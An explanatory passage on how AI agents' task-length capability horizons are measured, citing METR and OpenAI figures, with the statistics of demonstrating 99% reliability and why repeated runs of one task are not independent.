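*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its measurements on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that the newest models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks ten times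 as long would postpone the measurement problem by about a year.

Extrapolating from shorter tasks requires an assumption about how the success rate falls with task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21%. That assumption would have been too pessimistic here, though the longer tasks may also differ in kind.

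A horizon at 50% reliability also reveals little about rare failures. It takes 299 independent successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR runs each task six times, so a perfect record on the 31 longest tasks in the January suite would be only 186 successes. Runs of the same task are also not independent. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. If each task counts only once, 31 successes out of 31 would show, with the same confidence, that the agent succeeds at least about 91% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but says that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks.
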